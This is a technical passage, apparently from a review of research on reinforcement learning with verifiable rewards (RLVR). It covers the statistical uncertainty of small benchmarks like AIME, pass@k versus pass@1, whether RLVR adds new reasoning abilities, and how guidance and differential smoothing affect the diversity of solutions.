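### What thirty problems can show

AIME has 30 problems a year. A model's solve rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed, and its score is the average of 30 such rates. The score is uncertain because each rate comes from a limited number of attempts, and because another year's contest would contain different problems. With n problems and k attempts at each, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is

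SE = √(s²/n + v/(nk))

where s is the standard deviation of the solve rates across problems and v is the average of rate × (1 - rate). For an average accuracy of 50% and s = 0.4, v is 0.5 - (0.5² + 0.4²) = 0.09. The table gives the standard error in percentage points.

| Attempts per problem | For new problems of the same kind | For these 30 problems only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 5.5 |
| 32 | 7.4 | 1.0 |
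| Unlimited | 7.3 | 0 |

Extra attempts reduce the noise in each solve rate but don't add problems. With 30 problems whose solve rates have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error for new problems therefore never falls below 0.4/√30, or about 7 points. That standard deviation is realistic for models that solve most problems either nearly always or almost never. RLVR pushes models in this direction, raising both the number of problems with solve rates near 100% and the number at exactly zero.

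Comparing two models on the same problems is much more precise, because a hard problem is usually hard for both. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each problem, subtract the unguided model's solve rate from the guided model's.
2. Average the differences. This is the gain.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the differences by √n. This is the standard error of the gain.
4. Add and subtract about two standard errors to get a 95% interval.

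Suppose guidance leaves 20 of the 30 solve rates unchanged, raises seven by 20 points and lowers three by 10. The average gain is 3.7 points, with a standard error of 1.8 and an interval from about 0.1 to 7.3. With only the two average scores, we would have to treat them as independent, and the standard error would be 7.3 × √2, or 10.3 points, which is too large to show that guidance helped. If two models differ more, the standard deviation of the differences might be 18 points. The standard error would then be 3.3 points with 30 problems, and reducing it to one point would take about 320 problems.

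If each model gives one answer to each of n problems, and guidance corrects b answers and makes c wrong, the standard error of the gain is roughly √(b + c)/n. LLaDA-1.5's net gain of about seven problems on GSM8K would amount to two standard errors only if guidance changed the result on 12 problems or fewer, and that number can't be worked out from the published accuracies. Guidance helped in all 48 settings, which is stronger evidence than any one small gain, but the settings share problems and models, so they aren't 48 independent tests.

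Choosing the strength on the test problems biases the reported score upward. If ten settings were equally good and each score had a standard error of one point, the highest of the ten scores would on average be 1.5 points too high. The Qwen Pilot grid shows a gap of this size between the best setting and the average. With guided replacements, the base model scored 2.8 points above DAPO-32B at the best setting, but only 1.3 points above it on average across all ten. For ORZ-32B and UniReason-14B, the ten-setting averages were 0.4 and 0.3 points below the RL model.

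All these calculations compare two finished models. Supporting a claim about a training method also requires several training runs, because the same method can produce a better model in one run than in another. The Qwen team's training method gives extra weight to improbable tokens. The team repeated it four times and got consistent results.

### One attempt or many

The scores discussed so far are mostly pass@1. With more attempts, a problem with solve rate p has a pass@k of 1 - (1 - p)^k. In practice, researchers sample n attempts, count the c correct ones and compute the chance that k attempts picked at random from them include a correct one:

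pass@k = 1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders, as this invented example with two problems shows:

| Model | Solve rate, problem 1 | Solve rate, problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The RL model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model is better for someone who can check 256 answers with a program.

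### Whether RLVR adds abilities

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this reversal in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. Models trained with RLVR solved more problems at k = 1, but their starting models solved more when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly every problem that the RL model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones.

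One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number despite faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. The reversal also appeared in code, where passing every unit test by luck is nearly impossible.

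Their evidence that the base model already contains the RL model's reasoning paths is weaker. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token, on only two AIME problems and found that the RL model's answers had low perplexity under the base model. Averaging also hides the few tokens that RLVR changes most. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token answer are each 100 times less probable under the base model, the answer's perplexity rises by only about 5%, while its total probability falls by a factor of 10^20.

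Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so staying close to the reference did not preserve the range of problems the model could solve. Raising the RL model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's closed only part of the gap between them. Distillation from a stronger reasoning model, however, improved on the base model at every k.

The replies from 2026 look at individual problems instead of totals. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During ordinary RLVR, some of these became solvable, but the model stopped solving other problems, and these losses offset more of the gain as training continued. A falling total therefore doesn't prove that a model learned nothing new. When training updates came only from problems with no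 success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

Part of such a gain can be chance. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has about a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some "unsolvable" problems would be solved in another 256 attempts without any training. Sampling the base model again on the same problems would measure this effect.

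*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems where the base model's correct answers are rare. In its simplified model, training converges on a common wrong approach before sampling the rare correct one. This is likely with small groups of sampled answers, which often contain no correct answer to a hard problem.

Researchers still disagree about whether RL can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k, but it also cites Liu and colleagues, who say that longer RL keeps the trained model ahead. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, a planned progression of training problems, can take a model beyond its base. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the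 opposite view, finding that RLVR changed the output distribution but not the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors.

Standard training recipes seem mainly to concentrate probability on solutions the reference model could already produce. They also add some new ones, but further training can undo these additions. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. Raising a solve rate from one in 10,000 to one in two adds no new ability by the strictest definition, but it makes the problem solvable in practice.

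### What guidance does to lost diversity

If RLVR concentrates probability on a few solutions, its log-ratio includes that concentration, and guidance takes it further. Suppose a problem has two correct methods, one common and one rare:

| Outcome | Base model | After RL | Guided, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct method | 9% | 60% | 95.2% |
| Rare correct method | 1% | 2% | 1.0% |
| Wrong answer | 90% | 38% | 3.8% |

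Guidance raises accuracy from 62% to 96%, but it also makes the common method 100 times as likely as the rare one, up from 30 times. This shift does no harm on this problem, though it would lower pass@k on a related problem that only the rare method can solve.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces the concentration to two biases. Selection bias arises because training can reinforce only the correct answers it samples. A group of eight samples includes the common method above 53% of the time and the rare one 8%. Reinforcement bias would remain even if training could reinforce every correct answer, because each would gain probability in proportion to what it already had.

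The second bias can't explain lost diversity by itself, because proportional gains leave the ratio between the probabilities of two correct methods unchanged. In this idealised setting, the loss must come from sampling. Proportional gains would make an ideal log-ratio equal for both methods, so guidance would preserve their balance. A real log-ratio also reflects which answers happened to appear during training.

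Their remedy, differential smoothing, changes the reward according to whether an answer is correct:

- correct answer: reward - γ log p_base
- wrong answer: reward unchanged

For correct answers, this is the reference-surprisal bonus from the section on exploration, and it makes rare methods relatively more likely. Rare wrong answers get no bonus. The practical algorithm also gives wrong answers a log-probability term with the opposite sign, which concentrates the errors.

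Gai and colleagues prove that, at an equal distance from the base model, their reward does at least as well on accuracy and diversity as a bonus applied to all answers. (The paper prints the diversity inequality in the wrong direction, since lower values mean more variety under its definition.) In experiments with models of up to 8B parameters, differential smoothing improved both pass@1 and pass@k, by up to 6.7% on AIME 2024.

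They also explain why earlier studies disagreed about entropy. Rewarding entropy everywhere helped on Countdown, a number puzzle with many valid solutions, but hurt on MATH-500, where problems have fewer valid solutions. Penalising it had the opposite effects.

A log-ratio from a model trained this way should reflect less of the loss in diversity, but these experiments compare training methods and don't test guidance. The main results of the four extrapolation studies don't test this either, because they are average accuracies, not pass@k. The diffusion models decode almost deterministically, so repeated attempts would give nearly the same answer. High entropy in the ExOPD and D2-OPD students doesn't show that they use a variety of methods, because a model can word a single method in many ways. A test of guidance should report pass@k at several values of w and compare it with the tuned model's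 pass@k for the same number of attempts.

### Models and benchmarks covered

Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The Qwen Pilot, ExOPD and D2-OPD experiments used only Qwen models, and Fang, Wang and Pei list this as a limitation. Reward-Free Guidance adds two families of diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Results that repeat across Qwen models may depend on something in their shared pretraining, so testing a second family of left-to-right models would be more informative than testing another Qwen size.

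Models may also have memorised problems from old contests. The AIME 2024 problems had been public for more than a year when Qwen3 was released in 2025, while the HMMT November 2025 contest took place after the release. ExOPD's lead over its mathematics teacher was much larger on AIME 2024 than on the HMMT contest. With so few problems, this difference could be chance, but the newer contest is the safer test.

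Frontier models have since largely solved the mathematics and coding benchmarks used in these studies. The benchmarks can still distinguish between two small models that solve about half the problems, but they can't show whether guidance would help a much stronger model with the problems it still fails. That model's training may have produced few correct answers to those problems, which would leave the log-ratio little to amplify.
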